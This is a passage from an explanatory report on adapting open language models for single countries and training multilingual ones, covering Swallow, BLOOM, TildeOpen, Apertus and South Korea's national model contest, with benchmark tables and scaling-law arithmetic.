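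One of the team's experiments shows that local text can even suppress general ability. Instruction tuning on worked science, mathematics and coding problems, all in English, raised a model's score on Japanese mathematics problems from 75.8% to 85.9%. Adding Japanese conversations that contained no reasoning cut the score to 68.6%, lower than before any tuning. Okazaki attributes the drop to the model learning not to reason when addressed in Japanese. Its English scores in science, mathematics and coding did not fall.

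### The later Swallow models

The group, now at the renamed Institute of Science Tokyo, has repeatedly changed which models it adapts. It used models from the French company Mistral in March 2024, three generations of Llama between mid-2024 and March 2025, and Google's Gemma 2 in May 2025. Its latest main releases, from February 2026, start from Alibaba's Qwen3 and from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The newest model with the Swallow name, SwaFlow, belongs to a different line. Local Model Watch's *SwaFlow-3B-Instruct公開* (2026) describes it as a three-billion-parameter model that does not write text one token after another.

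The mixture of training data has changed as much as the base model. According to Okazaki, the 2026 models trained on 45% Japanese web text to teach them about Japan, 20% English web text to prevent forgetting, 20% mathematics and code, and 15% instructions with worked answers. Qwen3 Swallow trained on 200 billion tokens, of which about 90 billion were Japanese web text, roughly the same amount as for the original Swallow. GPT-OSS Swallow trained on 400 billion tokens.

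The Japanese corpus has shrunk from 312 billion characters in its first version to 187 billion in the version behind the 2026 models. The team still gathers the text from the public web, mostly Common Crawl, but now filters it with a classifier that imitates one of OpenAI's models.

The Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) and *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) report the 2026 results, which the table shows beside those of the first release. The gains are not directly comparable because the 2023 knowledge test used encyclopedia questions, while the 2026 test, JamC-QA, is harder and covers knowledge specific to Japan.

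| Release | Training tokens | Change in knowledge of Japan | English average against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 7B, 13B and 70B (2023) | 100 billion | +17.0 to +25.6 | Lower at every size |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 200 billion | +4.6 | Lower |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B | 200 billion | +3.6 | Lower |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 200 billion | +3.9 | Higher |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | 400 billion | +13.0 | Higher |
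| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 400 billion | +11.4 | Higher |

Adapting GPT-OSS raised its knowledge of Japan about three times as much as adapting Qwen3 did. The GPT-OSS adaptation used twice as much training text, but GPT-OSS may also have known less about Japan to begin with, and the team has not separated the two explanations.

The Swallow Project also tested the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after each stage of its training. Translation and knowledge of Japan improved during continued pretraining and barely changed afterwards. Instruction tuning mainly improved academic subjects, science and mathematics. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematics problems, improved mathematics, science and coding. These results from a single model support the split Saito and colleagues found between Japanese knowledge and general ability.

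The newer models did gain in mathematics. On AIME problems, GPT-OSS Swallow scored 23.3 points higher than its base model at 20 billion parameters and 15.0 points higher at 120 billion. Japanese web text is unlikely to have caused these gains, because the training also included worked solutions, rewritten mathematics texts and reinforcement learning. Much of that material came from foreign models. The team used GPT-OSS to write the reasoning in the worked solutions, and Llama 3.3 to rewrite code and mathematics from public collections.

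The exact figures warrant some caution. The larger GPT-OSS model lost 8.6 points on GPQA, an English-language test of graduate-level science, and the team does not know why. It suspects its testing method, in which the model always chose the most probable next token. In May 2026 the Swallow Project changed this method for reasoning models, partly because the models sometimes failed to finish. It also began running the AIME and GPQA tests four times to reduce the role of chance. The February gains on AIME and the loss on GPQA predate these changes.

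Reinforcement learning also had a limit. Okazaki's team gave the models from before and after this stage several attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The difference between the two shrank as the team allowed more attempts. Okazaki concludes that this training makes a model more likely to give a correct answer but does not let it solve problems that were beyond it. What an adapted model can do therefore still depends heavily on the starting model.

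### When starting from scratch does better

Some of an adapted model's parameters serve languages its new users may not need, so with enough local text, a model trained only on that text should overtake it. Longpre and colleagues measured how much text that takes. They trained multilingual models on one trillion tokens in 420 languages, continued training them on a single language, and compared them with models of the same size trained on that language alone from the start.

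For models of two billion parameters, the adapted model had the lower loss at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A team is therefore usually better off adapting an existing model if it has less than 144 billion tokens to train on, and starting from scratch if it has more than 283 billion. Longpre and colleagues had no clear explanation for why the languages differed.

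The compute threshold above which starting from scratch is better grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. Compute is 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, so the number of tokens needed grows as N^0.65. Doubling the size of the model raises the amount of text needed by about 57%.

Longpre and colleagues do not explain this rise, but the scaling law suggests a reason. An adapted model begins with a head start, as if it had already read some amount of text H in the target language. It also pays a penalty P, because other languages still occupy part of it. It stays ahead as long as

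B/D^β − B/(D + H)^β > P

The left side is the value of the head start, which shrinks as the team trains on more local text D. Once it falls below the penalty P, training from scratch is better. A larger model has more room for many languages, so its penalty is smaller and the team needs more local text before it should start from scratch. This fits the earlier finding that languages interfere with one another less in larger models.

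Comparing the amount of web text in HPLT 3.0 with this scale roughly shows which countries could sensibly train a model from scratch. The figures for 8 and 70 billion parameters are calculated from the N^0.65 rule.

| Language | Web text, tokens | 2 billion parameters (threshold 144–283 billion) | 8 billion parameters (about 355–700 billion) | 70 billion parameters (about 1.5–2.9 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
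| English | 16 trillion | From scratch | From scratch | From scratch |
| Spanish | 658 billion | From scratch | Depends | Adapt |
| French | 584 billion | From scratch | Depends | Adapt |
| Czech | 126 billion | Adapt | Adapt | Adapt |
| Finnish | 73 billion | Adapt | Adapt | Adapt |
| Norwegian | 52 billion | Adapt | Adapt | Adapt |
| Basque | 3.2 billion | Adapt | Adapt | Adapt |

At 70 billion parameters, only English has enough text in this table to justify training a single-language model from scratch. The 70-billion column is the least certain, since the largest models in the study had eight billion parameters. The table also assumes that each text is used only once in training. Repeating the text a few times would help Czech a little but would not change the answer for Basque.

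Longpre and colleagues point out that the thresholds also depend on how long the multilingual model trained and on its mix of languages. Developers today can start from far better models than theirs, which would probably raise the thresholds. The study also measures loss on text in the target language, so a Spanish model trained from scratch might predict Spanish text better than an adapted one and still be much worse at mathematics or code, having seen little of either.

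The comparison gives both models the same compute but does not count the compute used to train the adapted model's base. Training the two-billion-parameter multilingual model on a trillion tokens took about seven times as much compute as adapting it with 144 billion. A country that adapts a model someone else has trained and published avoids that earlier training. If no such model existed, a country with little text would still need other languages, but it would have to do the multilingual training itself.

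### Dependence on open models

Swallow's general ability came mainly from foreign developers' compute, and the Japanese text added local ability. How good an adapted model can be therefore depends on what those developers choose to publish. Fujii and colleagues show this by comparing Swallow with models that other Japanese teams had adapted from stronger models than Llama 2. Nekomata-14b, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen-14B, averaged 51.5 on the Japanese tests, while Swallow 13B averaged 46.3.

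Even without adaptation, Qwen-14B averaged 44.3, only two points behind Swallow 13B, because it was much better at arithmetic (38.8 against 20.4). On encyclopedia questions it scored 32.2 against Swallow's 64.0. A national team that adapts a base model one generation old can therefore lose most of its lead in the average score while its model keeps a clear advantage in knowledge of the country.

The original developers' decisions also limit how a model can be adapted. OpenAI released only the fully tuned version of GPT-OSS, and Alibaba did the same with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The Swallow team therefore had to continue pretraining on models already trained to converse and reason, and had to take care to preserve those abilities. Licence terms carry over to the adapted model too. Users of the Swallow Project's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025) must comply with both Meta's licence and Google's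 terms for Gemma. For its 2026 models, the team rebuilt its training data so that it could release the models under a licence that allows free commercial use.

Adapting an open model also does not give a country exclusive use of the method. NVIDIA released a Japanese version of one of its small models in February 2026, three days before the new Swallow models came out. Since the Swallow Corpus comes from the public web, a foreign company with enough interest in Japan could do most of what the Tokyo team has done.

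Some Japanese developers want to rely less on foreign models. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Tokyo company Sakana AI has so far adapted open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek for Japanese users. It has now begun work on its own model, Sawara, and plans to release a smaller version in early 2027. *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company will build Sawara from scratch to control the training data and methods. Building from scratch would free Sakana from other developers' release decisions, but it would have to pay to train the general ability that Swallow's builders got free from an existing model.

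## One model for many languages: BLOOM and its successors

Countries can share the cost of training from scratch by building one model for many languages. The best-known early attempt is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022. BigScience, an international collaboration, built it with time granted by GENCI, a French state agency, on its Jean Zay supercomputer. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered to take part, and the largest group came from the United States (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022, *BLOOM*). BLOOM was therefore not a French national model, although it had French public backing.

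At the time, companies kept most large models private and trained them mainly on English. BigScience wanted to release a large multilingual model that performed about as well as recent systems, and to document how it was made.

### A corpus chosen by speakers

The team built its own training corpus, ROOTS, with 1.61 terabytes of text and code. The team began with eight of the world's most spoken languages, then added more African and Indian ones. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. Volunteers listed 252 sources, and fluent speakers set the filters for each language. The team also asked some owners, such as the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text. About 38% of the corpus came from Common Crawl, through a cleaned collection called OSCAR.

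The table gives the size of some of the languages in ROOTS, with shares calculated from the total.

| Language | Gigabytes | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30% |
| Chinese | 262 | 16% |
| French | 208 | 13% |
| Spanish | 175 | 11% |
| Programming languages | 175 | 11% |
| Portuguese | 79 | 5% |
| Arabic | 75 | 5% |
| Vietnamese | 44 | 3% |
| Hindi | 25 | 1.5% |
| Basque | 2.4 | 0.15% |
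| Swahili | 0.24 | 0.015% |
| Yoruba | 0.09 | 0.006% |

BLOOM was trained on text in 46 languages, but four of those languages and code made up 81% of the text. Nearly half of the 46 were African languages of the Niger-Congo family, which together had 0.4 gigabytes. German, Japanese and Russian were missing, although the web has plenty of text in all three.

The tokenizer was more even across languages. The team wanted no language to need more than 10% extra tokens compared with a tokenizer made for that language alone. Of the six languages it checked, only Arabic missed the target, at 13%.

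Training took about three and a half months on 384 NVIDIA A100 chips. The model processed 366 billion tokens, which required about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, nearly eight times as many as Swallow 70B's extra training.

### Results against other models of 2022

In English, the natural comparison is OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size that trained mainly on English. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, BLOOM was generally behind OPT when the prompt contained no worked example, and level or ahead when it contained one. Le Scao and colleagues take this as a sign that training on many languages did not hold BLOOM back in English. The evidence is thin, because average scores on most of these tasks were close to chance. On HELM, a broader set of English tests, BLOOM scored roughly level with the original GPT-3 but behind OPT and several newer models.

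BLOOM summarised text better than OPT in a range of languages. For translation, Le Scao and colleagues compared BLOOM with M2M-100, a small model built only to translate. The scores below measure overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

| Translation | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 40.3 | 25.5 |
| English to French | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| English to Vietnamese | 28.5 | 35.1 |
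| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |

BLOOM was almost 300 times larger than the version of M2M-100 it was compared with, which had 615 million parameters, but it still translated worse in several directions. BLOOM was good at translating out of Swahili and poor at translating into it, which fits the Japanese study's results on translation. It also translated well from Galician, which was not in its corpus but closely resembles Portuguese. The 90 megabytes of Yoruba were not enough for useful translation in either direction.

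### Why BLOOM fell behind

BLOOM had about two training tokens per parameter. While it was training, DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, which favoured roughly 20. The team could no longer change the model's size, so it added 25 billion tokens of repeated text to the 341 billion in ROOTS. With the same compute, a model of about 57 billion parameters could have trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or a little over three passes through the corpus.

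The English scaling law from Longpre and colleagues gives a rough idea of what this imbalance cost. The figures below are calculated from it.

| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, counting all its text as English | 176 billion | 366 billion | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| BLOOM, counting only its English text | 176 billion | 110 billion | 0.01 | 0.11 |
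| Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 57 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A better balance would have cut the combined penalty by about a quarter. Dividing the text among languages may have done more harm. The penalty from limited text was between 0.07, if text in other languages was as useful for BLOOM's English as English text, and 0.11, if it was no use at all. The law comes from much smaller models, so all of these numbers are long extrapolations.

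Le Scao and colleagues' results on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, help to separate the causes. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems at the first attempt, and GPT-NeoX, an English-focused model from the research group EleutherAI, solved 15.4% with 20 billion parameters. Code made up a similar share of both corpora (11% and 13%), so most of BLOOM's extra size was of little use on this measure. That fits a model with too few tokens for its size. (BLOOM did pull ahead when both models had 100 attempts at each problem, by 55% to 41%.)

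But a smaller version of BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, solved only 7.7%, while EleutherAI's six-billion-parameter GPT-J solved 11.6%. The small BLOOM had trained on 48 tokens per parameter, so a shortage of tokens for its size cannot explain the gap. Either its corpus was worse or spreading the training over many languages hurt, and we can't tell which from this comparison. BigScience wanted text that people had written for other people, rather than text chosen to maximise test scores, and it criticised developers who filter mainly for performance. It did not train a comparison model on a different corpus, so the effect of that choice on test scores is unknown.

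Rival models were soon trained on far more text than BLOOM. The Llama 3 models of 2024 used 41 times as many tokens.

### BLOOMZ

BLOOM was also only a base model. In one test with French and English dialogues, it scored 5.7 for translation into French because it kept writing after finishing the translation. Cutting off the extra text raised the score to 37.6.

The team then tuned BLOOM on xP3, a collection of tasks phrased as requests and drawn from 83 datasets in 46 languages. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, was much better at following a request without an example. BLOOM had scored close to random guessing on multilingual tests of whether one sentence follows from another, what a pronoun refers to and how a story ends, while BLOOMZ scored well above chance. T0, an earlier model tuned similarly but only in English, did badly on these tests.

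Le Scao and colleagues summarise other results showing that models tuned on xP3 also beat T0 in English when size and design were the same, probably because xP3 has more varied tasks. But BLOOMZ solved only 12.1% of the HumanEval problems, down from 15.5% before tuning, probably because xP3 contained few examples of completing programs.

The tuning took little compute, since performance stopped improving after one to six billion tokens, less than 2% of what BLOOM had already processed. Much of BLOOM's weakness as a usable product was therefore easy to fix, but tuning could not give it the general skill that more pretraining would have.

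### The curse of multilinguality

A model of fixed size usually gets worse at each language when developers train it on more languages. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it with 120 training runs on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, giving each language in a mixture an equal share of the tokens.

They then added the number of languages, *K*, to the standard scaling law:

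loss = E + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

*N* is again the number of parameters, but *D* now counts only the tokens in the language being tested. With one language, K^φ and K^ψ both equal 1, and the formula becomes the standard law. The exponent φ (phi) shows how much extra model capacity each additional language takes up. The exponent ψ (psi) shows how the amount of text needed in each language changes as others are added. If ψ is negative, each language needs less text when the model is also trained on others.

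The best fit was φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Extra languages therefore take up model capacity, but each language needs slightly less text of its own. The law accounted for at least 87% of the variation in loss.

Serving four times as many languages multiplies K^φ by 4^0.11, or 1.16, so the penalty for limited size grows by 16%. To keep the model from getting worse at any language, N^α must also grow by 16%. Longpre and colleagues' results imply that α is about 0.45, so the model needs 1.4 times as many parameters.

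On the text side, K^ψ falls by about 5%. Because β is only about 0.15, this small drop means each language needs 32% fewer tokens. Four times as many languages, each with about 68% of the tokens, therefore need 2.74 times as many tokens in total.

Training compute therefore rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8, while training four separate models would take four times the compute of one. Countries that pool their efforts in one model would need about a third less text per language but only about 4% less compute.

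Adding languages harms a very large model less. If *N* and the total number of tokens stay fixed while the number of languages quadruples, both penalties grow by about 16%. But with α at 0.45, a model with 100 times as many parameters has about one-eighth the size penalty, so the extra languages add about an eighth as much to its loss. Longpre and colleagues observed that larger models lost less performance as languages were added, and that making the model bigger helped more than training it on more tokens.

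A frontier developer also does not have to give every language an equal share. All the Norwegian text in HPLT 3.0 would add only about 0.3% to a training run of 15 trillion tokens. A company with a large model can include Norwegian alongside English, code and mathematics, while a national team with a small model has to decide whether Norwegian should replace some of them. Frontier developers can therefore add languages with little sacrifice, which weakens the argument that a small country needs its own model because the large ones have no room for its language. The law is based on much smaller models, so applying it to frontier models is an extrapolation, but their larger size should make adding languages easier.

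### TildeOpen and balanced sampling

Developers do not always make good use of the room a model has for a language. About half of the training tokens for EuroLLM, a multilingual European model, were in English, and 27% were in five large Western European languages. Smaller European languages shared 9%. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Latvian company Tilde whose training data includes a larger share of these smaller languages.

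TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters, covers 34 European languages and was trained on 2 trillion tokens using LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Training took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, slightly fewer than for BLOOM, but with a sixth of the parameters and more than five times the tokens.

Even after a wide search, Tilde had only 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian, compared with 397 billion of English. It repeated the text of the smaller languages up to about two and a half times, which brought Latvian to 22.9 billion. It also changed the mixture during training:

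| Stage | Tokens | Mixture of languages |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 billion | Even |
| Middle | 1.35 trillion | Closer to the amounts available |
| End | 500 billion | Even |

The long middle stage let the model use the plentiful text in the big languages, and the last stage gave the small languages more weight. Tilde also adjusted its tokenizer so that the same passage took a similar number of tokens in each of its 17 main languages.

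Bergmanis and colleagues compared the base model with three others of similar size: EuroLLM (22 billion parameters), Spain's ALIA (40 billion) and Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion). The scores are percentages.

| Test | TildeOpen | EuroLLM | ALIA | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 84.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| School science (translated) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.9 | 72.4 |
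| Academic subjects (translated) | 59.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| National school exams | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 71.2 |

TildeOpen led on grammar and reading, and Gemma 2 led by a wide margin on all three tests of knowledge. The Japanese and Basque studies showed the same division between command of a language and general ability. TildeOpen matched the two European models, EuroLLM and ALIA, on knowledge with half as many training tokens as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as ALIA. On exams that pupils sit in their own countries, it beat both by about four points.

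The difference in writing was larger. Professional editors marked errors in a few thousand words of Latvian and Estonian from each model. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, EuroLLM made three and Gemma 2 made almost ten. In Estonian, TildeOpen made a little over half as many errors as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as Gemma 2. The sample was small, with two editors per language, but the roughly tenfold difference between TildeOpen and Gemma 2 in Latvian is unlikely to be due to chance.

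To test translation, Tilde tuned both its model, TildeOpen, and EuroLLM on the same examples. On an automatic quality score, TildeOpen averaged 0.834 and EuroLLM 0.825. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without that tuning, averaged 0.842. TildeOpen came closest to GPT-4.1 when translating from Ukrainian and Lithuanian, and was furthest behind when translating from English.

Bergmanis and colleagues credit the balanced sampling for the gains in language. But they compared TildeOpen only with other teams' models, which differ in size and data as well as sampling. TildeOpen's training text came mostly from public collections, including FineWeb-2, HPLT and MADLAD-400. If the sampling is responsible, Google could use the same method for Latvian in a future model.

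### Apertus

Apertus is the largest current public project of this kind. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the first version in September 2025, in two sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. The larger model had over 200 training tokens per parameter, compared with two for BLOOM.

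Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes further pretraining of the existing models on text, images and sound, with about 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. The new versions did better than the old ones on nearly every benchmark, and an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering raised the small model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

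The eight-billion-parameter Apertus led on knowledge and cultural benchmarks among fully open models of its size, meaning those whose data and code are public as well as their weights. This narrow group excludes open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, but Apertus beat those too on following instructions.

Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model is still well behind open-weight models of similar size on the Apertus team's own benchmarks, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

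Some of the gap may come from the data. The team trains only on openly available text, leaves out material with restrictive licences and removes pages whose owners have since opted out. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for its SEA-LION project, told Ibrahim that giving up this data affects general capabilities. The team also publishes its datasets, the opposite of what advocates of restricted data recommend.

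Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the release statement from CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its clearest success so far is in translation. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and Artificialy told Ibrahim that it often prefers Apertus for work in Switzerland's four national languages.

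The Zurich agency Liip tried both versions in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports the results for 20 questions, scored from 1 to 6:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 4.40 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.15 |

These scores measure little of what Apertus itself knows about Switzerland, because the chatbot searches the city's official documents and the model writes its answer from the relevant passages. The Apertus system also used a different search model. Liip found that Apertus cost about four times as much per token to run as Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, so it gave Apertus half as much text. When Liip asked how old Zurich is, Apertus 1.5 scored 6 in German and 2 in English, which Liip blames on the search, since most of the documents are in German.

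## National models against frontier models in their own languages

Chae and colleagues gave the same ten models exam questions in six languages to test whether national models are the best available for local tasks. They ran the main experiments before December 2024, so the models are now old, but the results show how much the answer depends on model size.

### Ten models in six languages

The researchers collected 787 multiple-choice questions, between 100 and 227 per language, from sources such as naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. Most concern a country's society, traditions, history or geography. Each model answered every question five times, and the table gives its average percentage of correct answers. The table leaves out English, in which GPT-4o scored 100%.

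| Model | Country | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.0 |
| Mistral Large, 123B | France | 95.2 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2 72B | China | 90.5 | 85.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X | South Korea | 90.5 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | 81.9 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
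| Ministral 8B | France | 86.7 | 55.0 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | China | 89.5 | 85.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | South Korea | 69.5 | 53.2 | 44.8 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Typhoon 8B | Thailand | 85.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
| Nordic Llama 3 8B | Sweden | 73.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

GPT-4o led in every language except Chinese. In Korean it beat HyperCLOVA X, from the internet company Naver, by 16 points. In Thai it beat Typhoon by 27 points, even though the questions came from an exam set that Typhoon's developers compiled.

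Qwen2 72B beat GPT-4o in Chinese by about four questions out of 109. Qwen2 7B got the same Chinese score as the 72B model, although it scored 13 points lower in Korean and 16 points lower in Thai. One possible explanation is that both had trained on the Chinese questions or very similar ones. The questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark that Alibaba uses to advertise its models.

The national models look better against foreign models of their own size. In Korean, HyperCLOVA X beat the large French model by 14 points and the large Chinese one by 16, which suggests that Naver's emphasis on Korean text helped. Naver does not publish the model's size, though, so it may not be the same size as the other two. Among the small models, LG's EXAONE did best in Korean, but it answered only about three more questions correctly than Qwen2 7B.

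Typhoon and the Nordic model allow a stricter comparison because their developers adapted both from Llama 3 8B. Typhoon answered about three fewer of the 227 Thai questions correctly than Llama did, and the Nordic model answered one fewer of the 101 Norwegian questions correctly. The Swallow models gained 17 points or more on questions about Japan, so adaptation can add local knowledge, but a model described as Thai or Nordic has not necessarily gained any.

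### What the native speakers thought

Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. The models answered questions about local customs and continued a passage from a well-known novel.

Typhoon looks more useful here than in the exam. For answers about Thai customs, the raters gave it 3.0 for fluency and Llama 3 8B 1.0. The adaptation seems to have improved the model's written Thai without adding much knowledge of Thailand. The Nordic model did worse than Llama even on fluency, at 1.3 against 2.6. It also scored lower than Llama in all the exam's other languages, probably because the new training overwrote some of Llama's knowledge.

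In Korean, the raters scored GPT-4o higher than HyperCLOVA X for cultural fit on the questions about customs (4.8 against 4.3) and lower on the novel (4.3 against 4.7). The two models scored almost equally for fluency. Korean had only three raters, and Chinese, Thai and Norwegian had two each. Agreement between raters ranged from fair to moderate, so differences of half a point mean little. The raters did notice errors that an exam might miss. For example, EXAONE, a Korean model, advised guests to wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding, which guests do not usually do.

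### How far to trust the study

In a supplementary test of newer models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.0 in Korean, slightly above HyperCLOVA X. LG's EXAONE 3.5 scored 75.2 with only 32 billion parameters, so a Korean model could still beat an American one twice its size in Korean. EXAONE remained 12 points behind GPT-4o.

Chae and colleagues also tested for a general home advantage. On average, models scored 77% in their home language and 65% in the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Part of it is also unrelated to national data, because every model scored highest on the English and French questions, and four of the ten models are American or French. The researchers warn that they did not adjust for how hard the questions were in each language.

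### South Korea's national programme

South Korea has since run a public contest to produce a model that can rival American and Chinese ones. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams in 2025, aiming to reach 95% of global frontier performance, and it drops teams after each round of tests. In January 2026 it eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, the games company's affiliate, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The startup Motif Technologies later joined through an extra selection.

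LG's K-EXAONE did best in the first round. The Korea Times (2026), citing LG, reported that it came first in 10 of 13 tests and averaged 72. The comparison covered only the five Korean teams, so it did not show how far any of them was from the frontier.

The second round, in August 2026, did include a comparison with foreign models. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, a panel of ten outside experts for 35 and users for 25. Within the benchmarks, 25 points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) lists the nine tests in the index, which cover office work, use of banking tools, coding, difficult science questions, factual accuracy and reading long documents. None is about Korea, so the index measures general ability.

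| Model | Developer | Index score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | 63 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 61 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). But meeting the 95% goal would have required a score above 57 (Money Today, *National Representative AI Second Selection*, 2026). Edaily later reported that another Upstage model, Solar Pro 4, scored 42, which is also well short of the goal.

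Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. The same day, the ministry said it was considering concentrating its chips on one company instead of dividing them among several, because frontier models were improving so fast.

All four teams could draw on Korean text, yet their scores ranged from 31 to 47, so most of the difference must come from something other than national data. Motif, the last team to join, had designed its own model architecture, tokenizer and training algorithm. This suggests that engineering skill was the main cause, though the index alone cannot prove it.

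The ministry nevertheless eliminated Motif because it did worse on usability and practical applications. Those are reasonable criteria for choosing a model for Korean businesses and public services, but as a result the contest's winners are not the teams closest to the frontier.

### Korean questions and closed models

The ministry's other benchmark, from South Korea's National Information Society Agency, covered seven areas, including Korean, mathematics, general knowledge and safety. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that SK Telecom came first with 13.4 points out of 15, against an average of 13.05. The published scores cover only the four Korean teams. Two academic studies from late 2026 did include closed foreign models.

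In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors in using it. They started with questions from three Korean benchmarks, which draw on professional licence exams, technical qualifications, and tests of Korean language and culture. They listed the facts and rules needed to answer each question, and GPT-5.5 then wrote new questions that relied on the same facts but demanded more judgement. The simpler questions required a model to decide whether a rule applied to a case, and the harder ones required it to decide which of several competing rules applied. After automated checks and human review, 287 questions remained.

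| Model | One rule to apply (78 questions) | Competing rules (209 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| K-EXAONE | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| A.X K1 | 56.4 | 37.3 |
| Solar Open | 41.0 | 28.2 |

The last three are the earlier models of the teams that survived the second round. The researchers built their questions only from originals that at least two of these three models had got wrong, and discarded any question that GPT-5-nano, a weak OpenAI model, could answer. The scores therefore exaggerate how far the Korean models trail in ordinary use.

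When the researchers supplied three relevant facts with each question, every model except the older, multilingual Aya Expanse got at least 83% of the simpler questions right. The Korean models had therefore lacked, or failed to recall, some facts about Korea that the American models could use unaided. On the harder questions, the Korean models mostly erred by misapplying rules they had recalled correctly. In a subset that kept the required knowledge the same, such failures rose from 37% of their errors on the original questions to 77% on the hardest ones. More Korean text would help with the missing facts, but the reasoning errors look more like a lack of general ability.

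A larger comparison, using 9,396 questions, came from Seoul National University in October 2026 (서, 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). Foreign models came first in all seven areas. Claude Opus 4.7 led in basic science, common sense, understanding literature and understanding emotions, and GPT-5.5 led in mathematics and harder science. The gap between the best foreign and best Korean model ranged from 3.7 points in basic science to 23.6 points in common sense.

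Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, was the best at following instructions, ahead of every Korean model tested, including LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0. Foreign models therefore do not always need enormous size to lead in Korean. But the Korean models in this study were not the second-round entries. SK Telecom's best mathematics score, for example, came from a light version of A.X 4.0, not from A.X K2.

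### What the Korean developers report

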